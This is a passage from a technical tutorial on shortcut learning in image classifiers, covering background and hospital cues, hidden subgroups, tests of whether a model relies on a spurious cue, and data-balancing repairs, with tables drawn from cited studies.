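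In a study of agricultural images, *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of image network on whole images from eight datasets. They then tested the networks on patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the four corners and the centre, enlarged to the normal input size. The difference between a cue's existence and its use matters here because they tested what trained networks could do with a patch, whereas Noyan tested what a model could learn from the background. The centre patch may also contain part of the plant.

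| Dataset | Guessing | Whole images | Patches | Patches, with classes equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | above chance for two of four networks |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | above chance for all four networks |
| Cassava | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | above chance for some networks |
| Sugarcane | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | no check |
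| PlantVillage (15 classes) | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | no check |
| Oxford 102 flowers | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% | no check |
| PlantDoc | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | no check |

Patch accuracy exceeded guessing on six of the eight datasets, but that count overstates the evidence. When Dalal and colleagues repeated the test for the four highest-scoring datasets with equal numbers from each class (last column), accuracy on DeepWeeds no longer exceeded guessing. Even in the original test, the networks' accuracy on DeepWeeds patches was about 11% when averaged over the nine classes with equal weight. A network that gave every patch the same label would score the same, so the 51.7% is probably little more than the share of one large class. The evidence is solid for OpenSprayer and mixed for WeedCrop and Cassava.

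For PlantVillage, 12.9% is below the 15.5% that always giving the same answer would score on the version Molhi and colleagues used, if the class sizes were similar. Noyan, however, reached 49% on the 38-class version using eight pixels. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but together they show how a dataset can contain a strong cue that a network trained on whole leaves hardly uses when given only a patch. The network may still use the cue in whole photographs but fail to recognise it in an enlarged corner.

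Molhi and colleagues tested a network that scored 98.97% on the original photographs, 96.62% when the background was blacked out and 23.58% when the leaf was blacked out. The network evidently relied on the leaf much more than on the surface behind it. But its training had included images with blank or random backgrounds, and the leaf's outline was still visible after the leaf was blacked out, so the figures are weak evidence about networks trained in the standard way. Finding out whether a particular model relies on a cue requires testing that model.

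### Place as a hidden attribute

A camera trap stays in one spot and fires when something warm or moving passes, so every animal it photographs appears against the same scenery. Each spot also has its own mix of species, so knowing which camera took a photograph helps predict the species in it. A table of labels alone would not reveal this correlation.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the consequences with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained on ten cameras, using images from even-numbered days, and tested on odd-numbered days at the same cameras and on nine cameras that the network had never seen. The remaining camera supplied validation images. These are the accuracies on images that contain an animal:

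| | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |

Cropping helped at both kinds of location, but the error rate at new cameras was still 2.4 times as high. A crop keeps some scenery and the camera's angle and lighting, so the background may not cause the whole gap. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap.

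Training on more images from the same cameras improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. Accuracy on cropped animals there was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images per camera, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap between familiar and new cameras to narrow with many more. The number of cameras that photographed a species is therefore worth recording in an audit, along with the number of images. The test set should also come from cameras that are not in the training data, because a random split of the images would put the same scenery in both sets.

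Later results vary widely. Fergus cites work on Canadian parks, where the best model scored 95.6% at training locations and 68.7% at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a study in Gabon that reached 90% on images from 227 separate camera stations. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), Jeon, Tian and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a large pretrained species-recognition model, at 546 cameras without training it on their images. It exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162, so a single average would have been a poor guide to any one site.

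The scenery and species at a fixed camera also change with the seasons. For each of 20 cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly trained BioCLIP 2 further on all the earlier images and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% without this extra training to 53.2% with it. They attribute the drop to the small, uneven samples in each period as well as the changes over time. A more careful training recipe raised the average to 82.2%. The audit should therefore include date even when the model will only be used at the same site. Beery and colleagues had earlier alternated training and test days because splitting at a single date made the task harder.

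An auditor can run the background-only test at both familiar and new locations to separate cues specific to one place from cues shared by similar places. Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* with videos of wild chimpanzees from 389 camera positions. They paired each of 5,070 clips with an empty clip from the same camera, filmed as close in time as possible. They then trained a network on the empty clips, labelled with the behaviours in the paired clips, and tested it on clips with chimpanzees. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each behaviour equal weight.

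| Video network (3D ResNet-50) | Cameras shared with training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that knows only how common each behaviour is | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Trained on empty clips | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Trained on clips with chimpanzees | 49.3 | 30.9 |

Predictions from empty footage beat the baseline by 17 points at shared cameras and by 6.5 at new ones. Most of the gain at shared cameras apparently came from recognising particular places. The part that carried over to new cameras probably arose because chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed where there are termite mounds. This part may be fair evidence, depending on the task. Real empty footage also avoids a problem with masking, which can leave the outline of the missing object in the picture.

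### Subpopulations that nobody labelled

Some groups are not labelled in the data. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

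Their clearest case is pneumothorax. It is usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up plainly on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained one. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure hid poor performance on the patients without a drain, who had not yet been treated and were in the most danger.

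They compare three ways to find such groups. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test data accordingly, which requires no model. For hip fractures, this showed that a model that detected 98.1% of real fractures overall detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical ones (at the neck of the thigh bone). The method misses subclasses the expert doesn't know about. In *error auditing*, an expert looks for patterns in a trained model's mistakes, which is how they found the drains.

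The third way is to cluster the test images by the model's internal features and look for clusters with high error. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known subclasses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because training encourages networks to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label, including variation that may distinguish the hidden group.

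Error auditing and clustering need a trained model, so they can only supplement an audit of the data itself. Before training, the most useful step is probably to ask someone who knows the field which cases look different and which are dangerous to miss. The columns already in a spreadsheet are a poor substitute for that knowledge. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information most readily available to developers.

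### Adding data from another source

When an audit finds cells with few examples, adding data from another source to fill them can lower worst-group accuracy. Compton and colleagues tested this with the four X-ray collections. They trained a network on one hospital's images, then on those plus a second hospital's, and tested both versions on both hospitals. They did this for every pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, which gave 108 comparisons. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of them (43%), even though the test included the hospital that supplied the added images. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

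They attribute this to pooling, which turned the hospital into a cue, as it had for the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the groups that a rule based only on the hospital gets right and fell on the groups it gets wrong. The damage also tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original. Some of that could have a simpler cause, since adding mostly healthy patients makes the disease rarer in training and the network less likely to diagnose it at any hospital. But the changes across groups suggest that the hospital cue still played a large part.

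Added data nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often reduced it for pneumonia, although the rates of both conditions differ considerably between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to detect, so the network relies less on cues that identify the hospital.

They also checked whether a model could identify the source of an image. On a set with equal numbers of images from each of four hospitals, a network that saw only the central 8 × 8 pixels identified the correct hospital 73.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. An auditor can run the same check for any recorded attribute. If a model can predict the source from the input, and the cross-tabulation shows that the source predicts the label, a model can learn to use the source as a shortcut. It makes sense to run both checks on the pooled data before accepting a new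 source.

### Label errors and coverage gaps

A cell can have high error because the training data contain too few such cases or because those cases are mislabeled. Fixing the first problem requires collecting more examples and fixing the second requires correcting the existing labels, but counts alone aren't enough to determine which problem is present.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give an example in which subgroup counts would have been misleading. A model trained to label bone and joint X-rays "normal" or "abnormal" did very well on images with metal hardware (prevalence 11%, AUC 0.98) and poorly on those with degenerative joint disease (prevalence 43%, AUC 0.76). An auditor looking for small subgroups would have flagged the hardware instead of the disease. A radiologist's review found that only 60% of the degenerative cases were labeled "abnormal", and the signs of the disease are also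 subtle. Collecting more cases with labels of the same quality would have repeated the labeling errors.

Label errors can also make a small cell look larger than it is. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds as waterbirds, those 35 images would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 38% of that cell. The smallest cells therefore need the most careful checking. An expert should relabel a sample from each without seeing the existing labels.

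More labelled images do not necessarily close a coverage gap. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found that including images whose species was uncertain improved accuracy, especially on difficult images, but did not help models transfer to new sites or study systems. The added images apparently did not vary the backgrounds enough to make up for the sites missing from the training data.

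## Testing whether a trained model relies on the cue

An audit can show that the training data contain a usable cue, but not whether a particular model uses it. The right test depends on which annotations are available. A tester with group labels can compare accuracy between groups. A tester with object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object, can change the background without changing the object. A tester with neither has to look for patterns in the model's errors or in maps of what influences its output, and both give weaker evidence.

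### Accuracy in each group

Suppose a model correctly classifies 93 of the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, or 70%. Another 133 images of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 133) = 0.078.

The model's true accuracy on this group could therefore plausibly be from 62% to 78%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

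| Images in the group | 95% interval around a score of 70% |
|---|---|
| 14 | ±24 points |
| 133 | ±7.8 points |
| 250 | ±5.7 points |
| 900 | ±3.0 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

The group size in the first row is roughly what a random split would have left in the Waterbirds validation set. The formula is unreliable for groups that small. If a model gets all 14 images right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all 14 right about 4% of the time. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem.

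Suppose a second model gets 99 of the 133 images right, or 74%. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of this size, the interval around the difference would be about 11 points either way, so the lead would be weak evidence that the second model is better. Testing both models on the same images allows a sharper comparison, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on six images and the second model is right on all six, equally good models would produce a split this uneven only 3% of the time. If they disagree on 20 images and the second model is right on 13, the figure is 26%. The lead is six images in both cases, so testers should keep the prediction for every image as well as the totals.

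Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in all four Waterbirds groups, the lowest of its four validation scores would average about 88%. Choosing the model with the best worst-group score biases the result upward, since that score is probably high partly by chance. Scoring the chosen model on a fresh test set removes the upward bias, but the downward bias remains.

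The "±" in a published table often leaves out the uncertainty from having few test images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report a worst-group accuracy of 75.8% ± 1.5 for standard training on Waterbirds, where 1.5 is the spread over three training runs and reflects only the randomness of training. A comparison between methods needs to account for both kinds of uncertainty.

As in an audit, several images of one subject provide less information than the same number of independent images, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) built their own version of Waterbirds and note that some birds appear in more than one image because the source has few distinct waterbirds. One remedy is to estimate the interval by resampling birds or cameras, keeping all the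 images from each together, instead of resampling single images.

Even a precisely measured gap between groups does not prove that the model relies on the cue. A gull in a wood may be harder to recognise because branches hide part of it. One check is to train a second model on data in which the groups are about equal in size and see whether the gap closes. Achara and colleagues did this with five datasets in which they had deliberately created strong correlations. These are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst groups for ResNet-50 on three of them:

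| Dataset (label; spurious feature) | Skewed training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (kind of bird; background) | 24 points | 3 points |
| CheXpert chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs; sex) | 41 points | 12 points |
| Camelyon17 tissue images (tumour; hospital) | 40 points | 28 points |

On Waterbirds the correlation in the training data accounts for nearly the whole gap. On Camelyon17 most of the gap remained after balancing, so something else, such as harder images from some hospitals, probably contributed. Checking this way requires enough minority examples to build a balanced training set.

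### The background swap

A background swap avoids the problem of unequal difficulty by showing the model the same object in different surroundings. The tester cuts the object out, pastes it onto other backgrounds and records how often the prediction changes. The object's pixels stay the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the new background or from the pasting. The method also works outside animal photographs, for instance on buildings in satellite images.

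The standard example is ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues made from ImageNet photographs for *Noise or Signal* (2020). It has nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. ImageNet has no object outlines, but many of its images have a box drawn around the object. The researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to find the outline within the box. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on each version of the test images, after training on either the unedited ImageNet-9 photographs or a set about four times as large.

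| Version | Content of the test image | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unedited photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
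| No-FG | Background, with the object's shape in black | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | Background, with a black rectangle over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Background, with strips of background tiled over the object | 40.5% | 43.6% |

Guessing would score 11.1%. The last three rows show how much a model trained on whole photographs can get from the background when no object is there. They do not show how much the background matters when the object is visible, which is what the gap between the second and third rows measures:

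background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

For the larger training set, the difference is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. Both mixed versions contain pasted objects, so the subtraction cancels most of any damage from cutting and pasting. That damage would remain if we subtracted from accuracy on the original photographs instead.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell by 19.9 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand, almost the same as the 20.7 points for the model trained on the nine classes. But its background gap, the drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, was only 6.0 points, less than half that of the nine-class model. Most of its loss had already occurred on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds come from the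 right class. With 4,050 test images, sampling error in each gap is below two points, so chance can't explain the difference between the two models' gaps.

In the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes alone. They could not explain why the gap was smaller with ImageNet. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes did not noticeably change it.

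They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the model answer with the background's class. The single most misleading insect background made the model answer "insect" for about half of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% is a worst case over many attempts, and it can only grow as the tester tries more backgrounds, so it cannot be compared between test sets of different sizes. It also does not estimate how often an ordinary background misleads the model.

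In an image-by-image analysis, the model trained on the smaller set classified about 35% of the images correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the same object had a random background. This figure does not control for the effect of replacing the background with another of the same class. The model's accuracy fell by 12 points even on backgrounds of the right class, so part of the 35% probably comes from the editing.

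### Errors that cutting and pasting introduce

Automatic cutting leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background around the object. A model may react to the edge or recognise the old scenery in the rim. The same-class control corrects for much of this because both versions have the same flaws, but a ragged outline can still make a bird harder to identify. The model may then use the background more than it would in an intact photograph, and the gap would overstate its normal reliance on the background.

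The black rectangle left by a removed object also carries information. Its size shows roughly how large the object was, and some classes tend to be larger in the frame than others. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect with a network trained only on objects against black, with no real backgrounds. It still scored about 23% on the background-only images, twice the guessing rate. The researchers didn't fill the holes with a generative model because it might have learned to paint an insect into the gap on a flower.

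A plain background is unlike anything in most training sets, so it may not be a neutral control. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three plain backgrounds: black, white and random noise in which coarse variation is stronger than fine detail, as it is in photographs. If a model's accuracy differs between them, the plain background is itself affecting the result. Unlike a random scene, a plain background removes the helpful cue without supplying a misleading one, so the two test different things. In the ImageNet-9 table, accuracy on black backgrounds is nine to ten points higher than on random scenes.

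Finally, the edited images are a selected sample. Xiao and colleagues dropped photographs on which GrabCut failed and removed very bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The results therefore describe objects that are easy to separate from their surroundings and probably leave out many small or partly hidden animals. Anyone reporting a background swap should give the number of images discarded and the accuracy on the unedited images and on the versions with same-class and random backgrounds.

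### Removing the cue inside the network

Some tests change the network's internal calculations instead of the picture. An image network processes a picture in layers, and each layer holds numbers, called *internal states*, for different positions in the image. Wang and Lu found that erasing the states at the background's positions removes the background's influence when done in early layers, but usually fails when done in later ones.

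They ran each network twice, on the original image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer, they replaced the original run's states at the cue's positions with those from the copy and let the rest of the network finish. They repeated this separately for each layer and calculated how much of the cue's effect the replacement removed:

share removed = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

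Each score is the network's output for the class it originally predicted. Suppose the score is 5 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer brings the score down to 2.3, it has removed 2.7 of the 3 points, or 90%. If replacement at a late layer leaves the score at 4.7, it has removed 0.3 points, or 10%.

Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" from the point where the share removed stays at or below 20% for three layers in a row. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, which has two spurious features (the scene and an accompanying object), this happened in 86% to 93% of cases, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other positions, including those corresponding to the object.

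The result shows that a tester who erases the background's states late in the network and sees little change can't conclude that the network ignores the background. It does not show that the network goes on using a background that is no longer in the picture, though the paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", could suggest this. Running the network again on the edited image does remove the cue's effect, and the formula uses that run as its reference point.

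The percentages describe only cases where the network already relied on the cue, because Wang and Lu kept only images in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score. One of their two networks was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes its answer from a separate summary state that they never replaced. Once the cue has reached that summary, replacing patches can hardly help, so some lock-in is a consequence of the design. The other network, a ResNet-50, has no such summary state but showed lock-in almost as often.

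### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the model's output for one class. It requires only the model and an image, so testers often try it first. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much that output would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. The map is brightest where the change would be largest.

The feature to which a model's score is most sensitive may not be the one that contributes most to it, as the two-weight model shows. After training with ten minority examples, the model has a core weight of 0.34 and a spurious weight of 0.22. For a waterbird on land, the core feature adds 0.34 to the score and the spurious feature, which has size 3, subtracts 0.66. The total is −0.32, so the model wrongly answers "landbird". The gradient map consists of only the two weights, so it marks the bird's shape as more influential even though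 the background decided the answer.

Other methods try to correct such problems. For each pixel, Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the pixel's change. For the two-weight model, this gives the right contributions, 0.34 and −0.66. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image, which makes the result easier to read.

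Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested four saliency methods on networks whose reliance on spurious cues they controlled. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check for reliance, they added the same cue to other images and counted how often the network's prediction switched to the cue's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the cue, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue served as controls.

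When an image contained the tag, the maps of networks that relied on the tag highlighted it. On hand X-rays, these maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. But maps of the control networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On dog photographs, the simple gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on background blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

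A tester who does not suspect the tag may also examine only images without it. To represent this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps of ordinary images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. But for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. That difference would help only a tester who had a clean network for comparison, and testers usually have just the suspect one.

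Their study of 200 people is better evidence about practice. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and only some of them knew about possible spurious cues. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method in this part. For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median ratings were:

| Help given to participants | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
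| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less confident but did not lead those who were unaware of the cue to reject the classifier. Only the concept test, TCAV, led people to reject it, and only if they had been told about the cue. TCAV requires the user to supply examples of a suspected concept, such as hospital tags, and measures whether moving the network's internal states towards that concept raises the class score.

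The dispute is unresolved, as *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the cue is unknown and argues that some may be effective. For now, it is safer to use a saliency map to follow up a visible cue that the tester already suspects. The tester chooses images that contain the cue, computes the map for the class that goes with it, and then adds or removes the cue to see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used that last step to establish which networks relied on a cue.

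Testers can also edit images without knowing where a cue might be. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) used small pictures of clothing in which every class had an artificial square in its own fixed place. They divided each picture of a sneaker into 49 patches and replaced one patch at a time with the patch in the same position from 50 pictures of shirts. The network's certainty dropped sharply when they replaced the patch that held the square. The drop was smaller when the shirt had bright pixels in that position, so the result depends on what replaces the patch.

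This search found the square without group labels or masks, but under very favourable conditions. A real background covers many patches, and swapping one of them may have no effect. The search also finds core features if the network uses them, so a person still has to decide whether the region belongs to the object. Hagos and colleagues say the method needs tests on other datasets to see whether ordinary regions would produce larger drops than spurious ones.

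### Looking for patterns in the errors

*Slice discovery* searches for sets of similar images on which a model does badly. One version, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried on X-rays, clusters images by the model's internal features. Other versions also use the labels and the model's errors to form the clusters. In each case, the tester looks through the clusters with the highest error rates for something the images share.

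Clustering can produce slices with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images of every kind, and an algorithm divides 1,000 test images into 40 clusters of 25. The worst cluster will typically contain six errors, an error rate of 24%, even though the model is no worse at that kind of image. The tester should therefore find the slices on one half of the images and measure their error rates on the other half.

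A confirmed slice still doesn't identify the cause of its errors. Achara and colleagues point out that the images may share one spurious cue or several, or may simply lack clear evidence for the right answer. Their own method looks for recurring places in the image where a network seems to use a spurious feature. It requires a label for the suspected feature, so it is a possible next step after slice discovery has suggested one. The method has four steps:

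1. Train two more networks on data with roughly equal groups, one to predict the task label and one to predict the suspected feature.
2. Make a saliency map for each of the three networks on every test image, divide it into a grid and rank the cells.
3. For each image, measure how closely the tested network's ranking follows the feature network's after removing what the balanced task network explains. The cells that produce this agreement form a *shortcut contribution map*. Reversing the roles of the two comparison networks gives a *task contribution map*.
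4. Find a small number of patterns, eight in the main experiments, that recur in these maps across images. Each pattern defines a *shortcut group*.

On the CelebA portraits, again with hair colour as the label, the task maps concentrated on the hair, while the shortcut maps for gender concentrated on the lower part of the picture, which includes clothing and background. Of the ten images that best matched one pattern, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. The network misclassified nine of the ten. On chest X-rays, the shortcut maps for sex concentrated around the breast shadow and outside the lungs. On Waterbirds, the shortcut maps were spread out, as expected for a background cue.

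To test whether the patterns were useful, the researchers learned them on half of the test images and used them to rank the other half by risk. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained clearly more than 20% of the errors. This supports using the groups to decide which images a person should inspect first.

The evidence that the maps show what caused the errors is weaker. Covering the cells with the highest shortcut contribution narrowed the gap between groups in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network, and widened it in the other seven. This may be partly because covering an eighth of a picture leaves most of a wide background visible. When Achara and colleagues instead weakened the shortcut cells inside the network and strengthened the task cells, the gap narrowed in all ten, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. They also warn that a cell can score highly because two networks both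 gave it unusually little weight, so the tested network may not have used a cell that appears bright on a contribution map.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per group | Group labels and enough images in each group | Which groups the model fails on, and how often | Small groups give noisy scores, and a group may be harder for other reasons |
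| Background swap | Object masks and a supply of backgrounds | Whether new surroundings change the prediction for the same object | Rough edges and leftover scenery can change predictions too |
| Replacing internal states | A mask of the cue and a matching image without it | How deep in the network the cue's effect can still be removed at its original position | A weak effect in a late layer can look like no reliance |
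| Saliency map | The model and an image | Whether a visible cue that the tester suspects deserves a direct test | It can highlight cues the model ignores and miss diffuse ones such as blur |
| Patch exchange | Images from two classes | Which small regions affect the model's certainty | It also finds core features, and can miss a cue spread over many patches |
| Slice discovery | Test images with task labels | Sets of similar images with many errors | Some bad slices arise by chance, and a real one does not reveal its cause |
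| Shortcut groups | Labels for a suspected feature and balanced training data | Recurring places linked to that feature, and images to inspect first | A highlighted place need not have influenced the prediction |

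## Repairing the data: collecting, balancing, pruning and synthesising examples

The most direct repair is to collect more cases that break the correlation between class and background, such as waterbirds on land. New photographs add birds, poses and scenery that the existing data lack, and they can provide examples for a group that has none. Rebalancing or editing the existing images is cheaper, but how well it works depends on what those images contain.

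### How many minority examples to collect

There seems to be no general figure for how many minority examples are enough, because the number depends on how easily the network can memorise and how large the majority is, as the two-weight model showed. When the groups in Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data were equal in size, very large models even did better on the worst group than any small model.

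Removing a correlation entirely by collecting data can take many new examples. In Waterbirds, the background carries no information about the class when the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds is the same on land as on water. That requires the product of the two minority group sizes to equal the product of the two majority group sizes, 3,498 × 1,057. Enlarging both minority groups to 1,923 images achieves this with the fewest new photographs, 3,606. Adding only waterbirds on land would take about 20,000.

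Full balance may not be necessary, and small groups can still be useful. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reached 89.1% on Waterbirds with only 56 training images per group, after discarding most of the majority images. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, so one trained from scratch would probably need more. They question the usual advice to "just collect more data", and more images collected in the same proportions would leave the correlation as strong as before.

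A builder can estimate whether collecting more minority images is worthwhile by training on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones while keeping the majority images fixed. If worst-group accuracy is still rising when all the minority images are used, more will probably help. The new images should come from many places and, where possible, from the same cameras and annotators as the old ones. If every new waterbird on land comes from one new camera, that camera becomes a cue, just as the hospital did in the pooled X-rays.

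### Balancing the groups

*Subsampling* discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps all the images but multiplies each one's loss by a weight, so that every group contributes equally to the total. For N images in four groups, an image in a group of size n gets the weight N / (4n). For a waterbird on land, the weight is 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4.

| Group | Training images | Images left after subsampling | Weight of each image after reweighting |
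|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 56 | 1.13 |
| Total | 4,795 | 224 (4.7%) | |

Instead of multiplying the loss, the training program can draw images from the rarer groups more often, which has the same effect on average. Both forms of balancing need a group label for every training image, and neither helps if a group has no images.

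Balancing only the classes needs no group labels, but it does not weaken the correlation between bird type and background. Cutting the 3,682 landbirds at random to match the 1,113 waterbirds would leave about 1,057 landbirds on land and 56 on water, so both classes would still have 95% of their images on the usual background.

Balancing also magnifies label errors in small groups. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 35 landbirds on land are mislabelled as waterbirds and join the 56 real waterbirds on land. Those 35 images make up 0.7% of the training set but nearly 10% of the total weight after reweighting. The labels in the smallest groups should therefore be checked before balancing.

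### Why reweighting can fade

Reweighting multiplies each example's effect on the model's parameters during training. With 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, a waterbird on land gets 3,498 / 56, or about 62, times the weight of a landbird on land. At large margins, an example's effect before reweighting is close to e^(−margin), so the two images have equal effects after reweighting when the waterbird's margin is larger by ln 62, or about 4.1.

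Early in training, when margins are close to zero, a difference of 4 is large. But a network that can fit every example can keep increasing all its margins. Once they reach the hundreds, a difference of 4 hardly matters, and the network approaches the same solution as it would without reweighting. Stopping early or penalising large weights keeps the margins small, so reweighting still has an effect.

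The effect of subsampling does not fade in this way, because subsampling removes majority examples that the network would otherwise have to fit. The model with private directions classifies unseen minority examples correctly when 36m/r² + 10m/n > 8, where m and n are the numbers of minority and majority examples. When subsampling makes m equal to n, the second term alone is 10, so the condition holds however easily the model can memorise.

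*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, cutting all groups to the same size (subsampling) lowers worst-group error for linear classifiers trained to maximise the smallest margin when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. On image data, Sagawa and colleagues found subsampling much more effective than reweighting for large models. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

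### How well simple balancing works

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets, including CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

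| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Subsampling classes | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |

Balancing groups did better than standard training on every dataset. The differences between subsampling and reweighting groups are too small to rank the two methods, since scores typically varied by one or two points between runs. Subsampling classes did worse than standard training on three of the four datasets. One suggested explanation is that subsampling classes may discard most of the few worst-group examples by chance.

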